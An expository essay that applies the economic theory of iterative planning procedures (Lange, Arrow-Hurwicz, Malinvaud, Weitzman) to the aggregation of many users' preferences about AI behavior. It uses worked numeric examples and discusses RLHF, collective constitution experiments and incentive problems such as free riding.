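# What iterative planning procedures teach about aggregating many people's preferences through AI

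## The problem, and the idea of a planning procedure

An iterative planning procedure is a method for making a joint decision when the knowledge it requires is spread across many people. A center proposes a plan, the people or organizations affected respond based on what they privately know, and the center revises the plan and asks again until it has one it can adopt. Economists developed the theory between the 1930s and the 1980s, mostly with factories and national economies in mind. A company that runs one AI system for millions of people has a similar problem. It must decide how the system behaves, but only the users know what they want from it, and even they may not fully know.

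People want different things from AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzes the instructions that 1,500 English-speaking people in 75 countries wrote for an imagined AI model. Most values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. The exception was truthfulness, at 49%, but people meant different things by it: some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Respondents directly contradicted each other on how human the model should seem and how strict its guardrails should be. The answers averaged 40 words, so they probably record what came to mind first, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately on which values it contained. A more careful survey might change the percentages, but it would be unlikely to reconcile those who want guardrails with those who reject them.

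*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a company cannot align an AI system by serving only the preferences everyone shares. A principal is a person or group whose preferences the system should serve, and the overlap between principals' preferences shrinks fast as their number grows. The values they still share are as general as "justice" or "welfare", too coarse to settle how a system should answer anything. The paper concludes that alignment has to be a negotiation among principals. OpenAI has taken a small step in that direction. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a single round of consultation in which the company asked over 1,000 people how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec (its written rules for model behavior), and changed some of the rules where the two disagreed.

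### Why ask in rounds

The obvious alternative, having everyone write down everything they want and then computing the best compromise, tends to fail even when people are honest. *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) gives three reasons: there may be far too much to say, people may have to spend effort finding out what they themselves prefer, and whoever receives the full statement can exploit it. Even an AI system with only 20 on-or-off settings has 1,048,576 possible configurations, too many for anyone to rank. But most people can say whether they like the configuration in front of them and which change to it they would welcome.

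Martin Weitzman, an American economist, made the same observation about factory managers in *Iterative Multilevel Planning with Production Targets* (1970). He argued that a manager could not write out every combination of inputs and outputs the factory could achieve, but could work out the relevant part if asked in usable terms. In that sense, the manager knows the possibilities implicitly. Weitzman thought the planners knew their own preferences in the same way, since they could choose between concrete alternatives without being able to state the formula behind the choice.

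Some recent evidence suggests that this holds for people instructing an AI. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose from 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, another received the instructions, and each predicted what the person would pick in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two choices were enough to predict as accurately as the written instructions did. Much of the shortfall came from how people wrote their instructions, because instructions that an AI composed for the same task predicted about as well as the choices did.

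Three points is a small gap, and about a quarter of the subjects did better with their own instructions. Lotteries are also far simpler than the question of how an AI should handle a stranger's medical worries. The experiment supports asking people questions over having them write essays. But Ellis and Huang fixed their questions in advance, so they didn't test whether later questions should depend on earlier answers, as they do in a planning procedure.

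### The general form

Each party that answers the center is a unit: a firm in the economists' models, a person in the AI case. A round is one proposal together with the answers to it. Edmond Malinvaud, the French economist who gave the theory its general shape, wrote a procedure as a chain,

B₁ → F₁ → B₂ → F₂ → … → P,

where B₁ is what the center sends in the first round, F₁ is the set of answers, and P is the plan at the end. To specify a procedure, a designer has to say what the center sends, how a unit works out its answer from the message and its private knowledge, how the center turns the answers into the next message, and when it stops. The center may look only at the latest answers, or it may keep all the earlier ones and build up a picture of each unit. Segal describes the resting point as a proposal that every unit accepts; until then, each answer indicates a direction in which the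 proposal would become more acceptable to that unit.

Suppose an operator must choose one typical answer length for an assistant that three people share. Ana would like 100 words, Ben 200 and Chloe 400, and each is happier the closer the length is to their ideal. The operator knows only that the right length is between 0 and 600 words. It proposes 300 and asks each person to say "shorter" or "longer". Two say shorter, so the right length must be below 300, and the operator proposes the midpoint, 150. Two say longer. The next proposals are 225, 188 and 206. After the fifth round, the remaining range is less than 20 words wide, and the operator adopts its midpoint, 197. Each person has given five one-word answers without having to name an ideal length.

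Economists' usual minimum standard for a good plan is Pareto efficiency, which means that no change would benefit someone without harming someone else. If only length can change, 197 meets this standard, because longer answers would hurt Ana and shorter ones would hurt Chloe. But "shorter" and "longer" don't show how much each person cares. Suppose that ten more words would be worth $3 a month to Chloe, while Ana would need $1 to put up with them and Ben 50 cents. These are marginal values, meaning what a little more of something is worth to a person under the current plan. If the answers grew by ten words and Chloe paid Ana $1.50 and Ben $1, all three would be 50 cents better off. So 197 is not efficient if people can pay each other. Money serves here as the numeraire, a divisible thing that everyone values and can use to express the worth of other things and to receive compensation.

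Many of the proofs assume that preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally, and is at least as happy with some of each over the week, fits this definition. A user might also be equally content with an assistant that plainly refuses a risky request and one that answers it in full. Convexity requires this user to like a half-answer at least as much, but many people would like it least. With such users, a center that improves its plan by small steps can get stuck at refusal, because every small step away from it is worse for them, even if a full answer would suit everyone else better.

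### From Lange to Malinvaud

The theory grew out of a debate over socialism. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without private ownership, machines and materials would have no genuine prices, so a planner could not allocate them efficiently. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. It would start with prices "chosen at random", see what managers and consumers decided to supply and buy, then raise the prices of goods in shortage and lower the prices of goods in surplus. Lange assumed this process would converge. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that no single person has all the knowledge a planner needs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think powerful AI reopens the debate because it can record know-how that used to stay in people's heads and process far more of it than any board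 could.

Lange also sketched a second economy, in which the board rations goods and assigns jobs according to its own scale of preferences. Andreff (2026), in *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning*, notes that trial and error leads to an optimal plan there too. Lange found no fault with this system's economic logic but refused to recommend it because it was undemocratic. A procedure can therefore converge without being legitimate. An AI company, for example, could run one that converges on the company's own preferences.

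Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, whose teachers included Lange, put trial and error into mathematical form in 1960. They did so, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) explain in *Preface*, because sending detailed information about tastes or technology is costly, so there is merit in leaving decisions to those who already have the information. They proved that their price rule reaches the best plan if returns diminish everywhere, meaning that each extra unit of anything adds less than the one before. According to an account from the Econometric Society, they also saw early on that convergence was doubtful in general. The intermediate plans need not be feasible either, as Albert and Hahnel note in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, so a board that stopped early might be left with a plan it could not carry out.

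Malinvaud first presented much of his model in 1960, at a French planning commission meeting about what information to send to state-owned enterprises and what to ask for in return. In his 1967 article, the center knows the available resources and has a function u that ranks outcomes, while each firm knows only its own technology. Malinvaud wanted a procedure to have four properties. It should be well defined, so that at every round the firms can work out an answer and the center can work out a next message and a plan. It should be monotonic, meaning that u(xₛ₊₁) is never lower than u(xₛ), where xₛ is the outcome planned at round s. It should be convergent, with u(xₛ) approaching u*, the highest value any feasible plan can reach. If possible, it should also be finite, reaching u* after a limited number of rounds.

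Monotonicity is useful when a procedure has to stop early. Suppose u* is 90 and the successive plans score 60, 75 and 82. A center that stops after three rounds has a feasible plan worth 82, and no round has made the plan worse. Weitzman's procedure approaches u* from above. The center begins with targets that are too ambitious and the firms show it why they cannot meet them, so its estimate of what it can achieve might fall from 120 to 104 to 95. This procedure also converges, but a center that stops at 95 has a plan that the firms cannot carry out. Since users of an AI system will not answer questions indefinitely, an operator has good reason to prefer a procedure that produces a feasible plan at every round.

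Malinvaud was just as concerned with limiting how much a planner asks of each unit. He held that getting accurate answers requires keeping to a few rounds and a limited set of numbers from each unit. Soviet planners had sent out burdensome questionnaires, which, according to Andreff, left time for far fewer rounds than a consistent plan required and led to fake data. Yet Malinvaud's four criteria don't cover speed or effort, so a procedure can satisfy the first three and still take a thousand rounds to get close to an optimal plan.

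In Malinvaud's 1967 model, the center already knows u, the ranking of outcomes, and he expressly set aside the question of where it comes from. When an AI system serves many principals, nobody has such a ranking. His 1968 article is closer to the AI case because the center distributes goods to consumers whose preferences it does not know. But the model fixes each consumer's share of total income before the first round, and Malinvaud treated the ethics of those shares as settled in advance. Somebody has to settle the equivalent of those shares for an AI system too, if only by choosing the plan from which the rounds start.

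### Why no planner used it

No country planned with Malinvaud's model. Andreff gives different reasons for France and the Soviet Union. The French planners dropped the idea of planning the whole economy in detail when they prepared the plan for 1971–1975. A year after Malinvaud's second article, they adopted FIFI, a macroeconomic model that simulated the effects of different policies but did not look for an optimum. Malinvaud's model also left out foreign trade, which was a problem for an open economy. The planning commission had no power to revise prices, because the administration fixed them in the public sector and other prices were free.

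Soviet mathematicians built something close to Malinvaud's scheme, a computer network through which ministries and large enterprises would exchange figures with the central planners. It had 1,050 computing centers by 1970. The planners first tested it with fictitious figures, and it worked well. But when they asked for the true figures for a 1976 to 1990 plan, the ministries and enterprises refused to send them. For shorter plans, they kept withholding information or sent false numbers, which made it easier to meet their targets and earn bonuses. Andreff argues that redistributing information also redistributes power, and that neither Malinvaud nor the Soviet designers had taken this into account. Their procedures also stopped once the plan was drawn up and gave nobody a reason to carry it out.

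In Hungary, the obstacle was partly weak computers. János Kornai worked there in the 1960s on a planning system with 18 sectors, but the procedure took so many rounds that crude approximations replaced it on the computers available. That obstacle has largely gone. An AI company can also revise its proposals whenever it likes, which the French commission could not do with prices. The Soviet failure is harder to dismiss, because faster computers would not have prevented it and the successful trial on invented figures did not reveal the problem. An operator who tests a procedure only on simulated users could be surprised in the same way.

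Anyone who designs or judges a procedure of this kind can ask three questions. Does it settle on a worthwhile plan before people lose patience? How much information must each person provide? Is it in each person's interest to answer honestly? Theorists took up the third question late. In 1960, Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages, perhaps to a "message center", and a rule assigns an outcome to every set of messages. For the next decade, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), research focused on how much information and computing mechanisms require. Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility only in 1972. It requires that telling the truth be each participant's best strategy whatever the others do. Albert and Hahnel observe that the planning procedures of Malinvaud, Weitzman and their contemporaries assumed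 truthful answers.

The example of the three people who share an assistant shows what that assumption leaves out. Suppose the operator collects everyone's marginal values, adds ten words if the total is positive, and divides the gain equally. If Ana honestly reports a loss of $1, she receives $1.50. If she claims a loss of $1.40, the operator still adds the ten words, and she receives about $1.77.

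## Deciding what the people share and what they can report

Ana gains by lying because all three users get the same answer length. If each of them had a personal length setting, Ana would set hers to 100 words, and misstating her wishes would only get her an assistant she liked less. The operator therefore first decides which features of the system people will share.

A shared behavior, such as a policy on which medical questions to refuse, is the same for everyone the system serves. Economists call this a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and the operator cannot supply it to some users and withhold it from others. People can still dislike a public good. A stricter refusal policy might be worth $4 a month to one user and annoy another, but it applies to both. Computing time is not a public good, because each person has a separate share and Chloe can't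 use an hour that goes to Ben.

Public goods give people a reason to understate how much they value them, which is known as the free-rider problem. Suppose a better check on the assistant's medical answers would cost $6 a month, and is worth $4 to Ana, $3 to Ben and $2 to Chloe. Together they value it at $9, so they should have it. The operator asks each person what the check is worth to them and divides the cost in proportion to the answers. If everyone is honest, Ana pays $2.67. If she alone understates her value and claims it is $1, the reported total is still $6, so the operator buys the check and she pays only $1. But Ben and Chloe can reason the same way, and if the reports add up to less than $6, nobody gets the check.

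Someone who understates the value of computing time gets less of it. In a group of three, Ana might still gain a little by understating, because her demand affects the price. In a group of a million, she would hardly move the price, so she would have little to gain by being dishonest. For a behavior that everyone shares, a larger group increases the temptation to understate its value, because each person can expect the others to pay for it.

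### How much could be personal

Making features personal quickly reduces the number of shared configurations to choose from. If 17 of an assistant's 20 on-or-off settings become personal, the three that remain shared have 8 possible configurations instead of more than a million. One reason OpenAI gives for investing in personalization is that it expects no single set of behaviors will ever suit everyone. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to letting users and developers customize its models within guardrails that reduce the risk of real harm.

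Some features have to stay shared because they affect people other than the user. Someone who switched off an assistant's caution about weapons would put strangers at risk, and those strangers could not change the setting. The limits on what each user may change are also shared, and so are the defaults, at least for the many people who never open the settings. OpenAI considers defaults powerful enough to ask the public about them, and has raised the possibility of offering several, each reflecting a different set of values.

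Personalization probably removes the easier disagreements first, such as those over tone and length, which can vary from user to user with little effect on anyone else. The remaining questions will include many on which people object to each other's choices, so a shorter list won't necessarily make agreement easier.

### What people could pay with

For the shared part, the operator needs to know how much people care and may also need a way to compensate those who lose out. Both require a numeraire, a common unit of value. Money is the most flexible option and allows payments like Chloe's to Ana, but it favors the rich. If Chloe earns ten times as much as Ana, the $3 Chloe would pay for ten more words may be a smaller sacrifice than the $1 Ana would need to accept them. Paying compensation also gives people a reason to open extra accounts and complain from each.

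Usage credits avoid some of this, since every subscriber can start with the same number. But suppose each user gets 1,000 messages a month, and Ben sends 300 while Chloe sends all 1,000. Ben can offer 700 messages he wouldn't have used for the policy he wants, while Chloe would have used every message she offers. Credits therefore favor light users when people bid for a policy, and they are useless for compensating light users when the policy goes against them. If users could sell their credits, wealth would matter again.

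An operator could instead give everyone 100 voting points to spread over ten questions. The points show which questions matter most to each person, and they favor people who care about only one or two. With points, the operator can compensate someone only with more influence over another question. If there is only one question, the points have no other use, so everyone spends all 100 on it and the result is an ordinary vote.

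The last option is to have no numeraire and ask people only which of two things they prefer, or whether they approve. Wealth and usage then no longer matter, but a minority with a lot at stake has no way to show it. Procedures without payments exist, though they have less information to work with. Nearly all the methods AI developers now use to collect preferences work this way.

### How training aggregates without saying so

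Developers commonly train models on comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a score for each answer, and then trains the model to produce answers that score highly. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual formula gives answers a and b the scores u(a) and u(b), and assumes that a wins a comparison with probability

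e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Each answer has one score, whoever the rater is, so fitting the scores combines everyone's preferences into a single ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking it is. They proved that the fitted scores put the answers in the order of their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average:

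BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ p(a,b),

where A is the set of possible answers, the sum runs over every b in A, and p(a,b) is the share of comparisons with b that a wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and no restriction on the scores the fit can assign. Real training data only approximates these conditions.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. Suppose 60 of 100 students come from richer families. They like essay advice alone best, then the same advice with a short note about the grant, and a full guide to the grant least. The other 40 prefer the advice with the note, then the guide, then the advice alone. The answers then win these shares of their comparisons:

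| Answer | Against advice alone | Against advice with note | Against full guide | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Advice with note | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Full guide | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Training favors the advice with the note, although 60 students like the advice alone best. If the raters had compared only those two answers, the advice alone would have won 60 to 40. Adding the guide reversed the result, even though the guide is nobody's first choice and no student's opinion changed. Whoever chooses which answers raters compare therefore has some control over the outcome.

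Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 richer students pretend to like the note least, its average falls to 59.5% and the advice alone wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to reward this kind of misreporting, so training on pooled comparisons can reward it too.

If 80% of students are richer, as in the paper's illustration, the advice alone wins by 80% to 60% without anyone lying. That may be a bad outcome. Suppose the note causes each richer student one unit of annoyance and gives each poorer student 50 units of benefit. Its average benefit is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units, but the comparisons show only which answer each student preferred, not by how much. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Some methods can in favorable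 cases, such as when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. Ranking by average benefit is also risky, as the paper acknowledges, because it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

The disagreement does leave traces in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a range of scores to each answer instead of a single score, using a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer, the harmful answer got the higher single score 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13% in the better of two versions, though accuracy on harmless prompts fell by two points. A developer could use the same technique to find the questions on which people disagree and then ask about those directly. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems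 in Differentiable Social Choice* that machine learning systems often combine people's preferences in ways that nobody has examined as a social choice.

### Asking the public about written principles

Developers also train models to follow written principles, and the public has had a more visible part in this process. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on up to 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275, mostly by removing duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training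 on principles could not implement, such as having the AI report crimes.

To choose among the rest, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of a large group and 40% of a small one agree, the statement scores 0.38. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing constitution contained. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have scored 0.72 and narrowly failed.

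*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes the process as a kind of majority rule. The criticism is right about minorities that are spread across the groups. Multiplying the two shares stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one, but it protects only people whose votes are distinctive enough to form a group. A rule that would badly hurt 5% of the people in each group would still score about 0.90 and pass easily if everyone else agreed with it.

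The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. The public's input therefore changed the model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully the model followed it. They also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict. For a planner, how to resolve such conflicts is the most important question, since almost everyone favors both honesty and kindness until they have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

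OpenAI's 2025 consultation started by asking participants in 19 countries to rank concrete answers. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. A researcher and an automated system each turned these disagreements into proposed rule changes, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OpenAI says it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

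*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) went further with material from the same study. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. These ratings record how much people care, which rankings cannot. But nothing limits the total, so a person can rate every criterion 10 or −10. The scoring rule also multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Sixteen people who give a criterion an average of 5 therefore add only as much to an answer's score as one person who writes a new criterion and rates it 10.

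In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, so the scores predict people's preferences better than chance, but not well enough to replace asking them. Of these participants, 685 had taken part in the original study and returned to prompts they had already seen. This is the closest any of these exercises came to a second round, though the returning participants ranked new answers rather than revising the criteria.

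Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, which directly shapes the model's behavior, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank colleagues and external reviewers for their feedback, and list several Claude models among the authors. Anthropic has also asked the public about AI on a much larger scale. It surveyed 51,993 Americans about their attitudes in late 2025, and for its *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. A company can learn what worries people from both studies, but neither was designed to collect people's answers to a draft rule, which a planning procedure needs.

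### Whether people have values to report

All of this assumes that people have values the center can draw out, and Hayek's argument against planning casts doubt on that. The knowledge he had in mind was "of the kind which by its nature cannot enter into statistics." The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the point to AI in Project Syndicate in 2023. A model might absorb all existing data, but Hayek was also concerned with how markets produce new information as circumstances change. Acemoglu added that a planner with good information can still be dangerous. In the early 1930s, Stalin used what he knew about Ukraine's harvests to take as much grain as possible while millions starved.

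Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are more optimistic about what AI can collect. They model a headquarters and two local managers. If a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred, the business does better when she owns the assets that depend on it, because ownership gives her a reason to keep learning. Once AI can record and transfer what she knows, central ownership is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which her effort's yield rises when headquarters directs both managers' assets together, and α is the fraction of her effort's value that she could realize without headquarters. If joint direction doubles the yield, central ownership is better as long as she could realize less than a third of the value without headquarters.

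One of their examples is a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, which a local shopkeeper once knew and a retailer can now find in its sales data. The data exists because customers buy ice cream separately and often. Users don't buy a refusal policy on its own, and when they switch between rival assistants, the switch reflects price, speed and hundreds of behaviors at once. An AI system therefore has far less evidence about what people want from shared behavior, and the operator still has to ask them.

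*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a simulated computational planner with two simulated markets, one of which had extra hedging and price smoothing. Each artificial economy had 150 sectors and 140 firms, and the score combined eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption. In the main ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the improved one. The planner also did better in five further economies, and in searches for shocks that would make it lose. These results might seem to show that planners can now overcome Hayek's objection.

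The author lists the reasons not to trust the result. In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and none could enter. The program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. The planner also knew the production technology and received a summary of the hidden local information, which Hayek thought a planner could not obtain. Its estimates of demand were off by only about 3%. A test of honest reporting had a similar flaw, because the program compared each report with an independent signal of the person's true need and penalized large gaps. No such signal exists for how much someone values a refusal policy. The simulation shows that the computations are easy, but it doesn't show whether a center can find out what people want.

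*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they need them, so they may have no settled preference to report when asked. Some values may not be comparable, in which case a person has no rate at which to trade one for the other. Even if preferences were measured perfectly, their sum might not reflect people's welfare or what they could accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate these standards. They also expect many systems with different standards, which would leave less to settle for each one.

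A defender of planning procedures can reply with Weitzman's point that people can choose between concrete alternatives even if they can't state everything they based the choice on. Much of what Hayek called local knowledge can enter a plan through these choices, and if circumstances change, the center can ask people again.

This reply works best for features people have lived with, like answer length. It doesn't help when someone has never faced the situation a policy covers, or can't compare two values and so expresses no preference. The center may mistake that for indifference and conclude that it can change the policy without making that person worse off. If preferences form in response to the questions, the starting point matters too. Suppose Ben welcomes longer answers up to 180 words when the first proposal is short, but welcomes cuts only down to 260 words when it is long. The procedure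 could then stop at either length with his approval, and whoever made the first proposal would have determined which.

Local questions also leave open what the center should ask about. It could ask each person how much a change in the refusal policy is worth to them, or whether they could accept the change as a rule for everyone. The second question is closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, and an operator could also ask it in rounds. But a person who answers "I could accept that" gives no amount, so the center would learn less about whom to compensate and by how much.

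## Choosing what the center sends when people get separate shares

An operator that divides computing time among its users has an easier task than one that sets a refusal policy, because each person receives a separate share. The operator can announce a price and ask how much time each person would buy, or propose a share to each person and ask what a little more would be worth to them. Either way, it can use only the latest answers or all the answers so far. These designs differ in how much effort they require from people, whether the operator can stop early, and how they fail.

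### Sending prices

Suppose Chloe and Ben have to divide ten hours of computing time. At a price of p dollars an hour, Chloe would buy 12 − p hours and Ben 8 − p, though never less than zero. The operator doesn't know these formulas. At $5, Chloe buys 7 hours and Ben buys 3, which uses all ten. This is also the most valuable division, because a little more time is worth $5 an hour to each of them, so moving time from one to the other would gain nothing.

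The operator can find this price with the rule that Arrow and Hurwicz put into mathematical form. As Andreff writes it,

pₛ = max{0, pₛ₋₁ + ρ(zₛ₋₁ − w)},

where pₛ is the price in round s, zₛ₋₁ is the total that people asked for in the previous round, w is the amount available, and ρ is an adjustment rate that the center chooses in advance. Suppose the price starts at zero and ρ is 0.25. Chloe asks for 12 hours and Ben for 8, which is ten too many, so the price rises by a quarter of ten, to $2.50. The next prices are $3.75 and $4.375, and each round halves the distance to $5. If ρ is 1, the price jumps to $10, falls to $2, rises to $8, and then alternates between $2 and $8 forever.

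The right rate depends on how strongly demand responds to the price, which the operator doesn't know. For Chloe and Ben, any rate below 1 works. If 500 people like Chloe and 500 like Ben shared 5,000 hours, the rate would have to be below 0.002. Malinvaud's formula for dividing goods among consumers avoids this problem by working in percentages:

pₛ/pₛ₋₁ − 1 = a(zₛ₋₁/w − 1).

If people ask for 60% more than there is and a is 0.5, the price rises by 30%. As the price nears $5, each round roughly halves the remaining distance, whether two people or a thousand share the time. The price has to start above zero, since any percentage of zero is zero.

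In a price procedure, the center only has to send everyone the same price and add up their answers. Each person has to work out how much they would want at that price. But if the operator stopped at $3.75, when Chloe and Ben want a total of 12.5 hours, the operator would still have to decide who gets fewer hours than they want.

### Sending shares

Malinvaud's second rule reverses the messages. The center proposes a share for each person, and each person answers with the value of a little more. The center then moves time from people with below-average values to people with above-average ones. In symbols, person i's share changes by

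αRᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

where πᵢ is the person's marginal value, Rᵢ is their fixed share of total income, π̄ is the average marginal value weighted by those income shares, and α sets the size of the step. The changes add up to zero, so every proposal divides exactly what there is, as long as the steps are small enough that nobody's share becomes negative.

Suppose Chloe and Ben start with 5 hours each and have equal income shares. A little more time is worth $7 an hour to Chloe and $3 an hour to Ben. With α at 1, the center moves one hour from Ben to Chloe, leaving her with 6 hours and him with 4. Chloe pays $5, the average of their two values, for an hour worth $6.50 to her, and Ben receives $5 for an hour worth $3.50 to him, so each gains $1.50. The next two rounds bring them to 6.5 and 3.5 hours, then 6.75 and 3.25. In these later rounds, the rule also corrects the payments to keep each person's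 total at the income share the center fixed at the start.

The operator can stop after any round and carry out the current division. But Andreff notes that the center has to compute a separate proposal for every person, which is more work than announcing one price. People may also find it harder to say how much a little more time is worth to them than to say how much time they want.

Planners designed similar procedures for production. In Kornai and Liptak's *Two-Level Planning* (1965), the center divides resources among sectors, which report how much they would gain from having more of each resource. Albert and Hahnel point out that this procedure gets as close to the best plan as the center likes but may never reach it, and that each sector must receive enough to operate. Heal's 1969 procedure moves resources to the firms where they add the most. Each plan it produces is feasible and at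 least as good as the one before, but in *The Economics of Increasing Returns* (1998), Heal concedes that the center has to gather a lot of information.

Weitzman's center also sends quantities, but it starts with targets that are too high. Suppose an operator asks a data center to handle 80,000 text requests and 30,000 image requests an hour. The data center can handle at most 100,000 text requests an hour, and each image request uses as much capacity as two text requests. Its managers answer that they could handle 80,000 text requests and 10,000 image requests, and that each additional image request would mean handling two fewer text requests. From that answer, the operator can rule out every other combination that would exceed the same capacity. If each unit has a finite number of straight-line limits like this one, the procedure finishes in a finite number of rounds.

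The units cannot meet Weitzman's targets until the end, but he also offered a way to stop early. The center can choose the best mix of the answers it has received, because the units have shown that they can carry those answers out. This works once some mix fits the available resources, and further rounds never make the best mix worse.

### Remembering every answer

In Weitzman's procedure, the center must remember what it has ruled out, whereas the two rules for Chloe and Ben use only the latest answers. George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe devised another procedure that uses earlier answers, for problems in which all relationships are linear, and Malinvaud generalized it in 1967. The center sends prices and records what each unit chooses. It assumes that each unit could also carry out any mixture of its recorded choices, finds the best plan on that assumption, and uses that plan to set the next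 prices.

Suppose Chloe and Ben also report the total worth to them of the hours they ask for. At a price of zero, Chloe asks for 12 hours worth $72, and Ben asks for 8 hours worth $32. The center therefore treats each hour as worth $6 to Chloe and $4 to Ben. Its best plan gives Chloe all ten hours, and it sets the next price at $6. Now Chloe asks for 6 hours worth $54, and Ben asks for 2 hours worth $14. From these reports, the center works out that Chloe's first 6 hours are worth $9 each on average and her next 6 are worth $3 each, while Ben's first 2 are worth $7 each and his next 6 are worth $3 each. It gives Chloe 6 hours and Ben 2. Either of them would get about $3 an hour from the remaining 2 hours, so the center sets the next price at $3.

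The table compares the first five rounds of the three procedures. The best division is worth $79 in total. For the procedure with a memory, the table lists the least that the center's best plan could be worth, given the answers so far.

| Round | Sending prices: price (hours requested) | Sending shares: Chloe's and Ben's hours (total value) | Remembering answers: price (value of best plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
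| 1 | $0 (20) | 5 and 5 ($75.00) | $0 ($60.00) |
| 2 | $2.50 (15) | 6 and 4 ($78.00) | $6.00 ($74.00) |
| 3 | $3.75 (12.5) | 6.5 and 3.5 ($78.75) | $3.00 ($77.00) |
| 4 | $4.38 (11.3) | 6.75 and 3.25 ($78.94) | $4.50 ($78.50) |
| 5 | $4.69 (10.6) | 6.88 and 3.12 ($78.98) | $5.25 ($78.88) |

Memory doesn't save many rounds in such a small problem, but the operator no longer has to choose an adjustment rate and risk choosing a bad one. It also provides a feasible plan after every round. But the center has to store every answer, solve a larger problem each time, and know at least one feasible plan at the start.

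Malinvaud's center approximates each unit's set of possible choices from the inside, by adding choices it knows to be possible, while Weitzman's works from the outside, by ruling out impossible ones. Weitzman hoped his approach would take fewer rounds, because a shape with flat sides usually has far fewer sides than corners. For example, a cube in 10 dimensions has 20 sides and 1,024 corners. He also thought his approach was more realistic, since managers rarely volunteer that they could do more.

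### When smaller steps are not enough

A lower adjustment rate stops the cycle between $2 and $8, but it doesn't always help this much. Suppose people regard two servers as interchangeable. Everyone wants the cheaper one, so the center raises its price until the other is cheaper, and then everyone switches. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (2024) studies trial-and-error price adjustment, which economists call tâtonnement, in this kind of market. With a fixed step, prices quickly get close to the right level but may keep fluctuating around it by an amount that depends on the step's size. An operator could probably choose a step small enough that the fluctuations don't matter.

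Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, described an economy in which no step is small enough. It has three people and three goods, which could be computing time, storage and bandwidth. The first person owns all the computing time and wants computing time and storage in equal amounts. The second owns the storage and wants storage and bandwidth. The third owns the bandwidth and wants bandwidth and computing time. If the prices are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the excess demand for computing time is

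p₃/(p₃ + p₁) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂).

The first term is what the third person buys and the second is what the first person sells. The other two goods follow the same pattern, and demand matches supply only when all three prices are equal.

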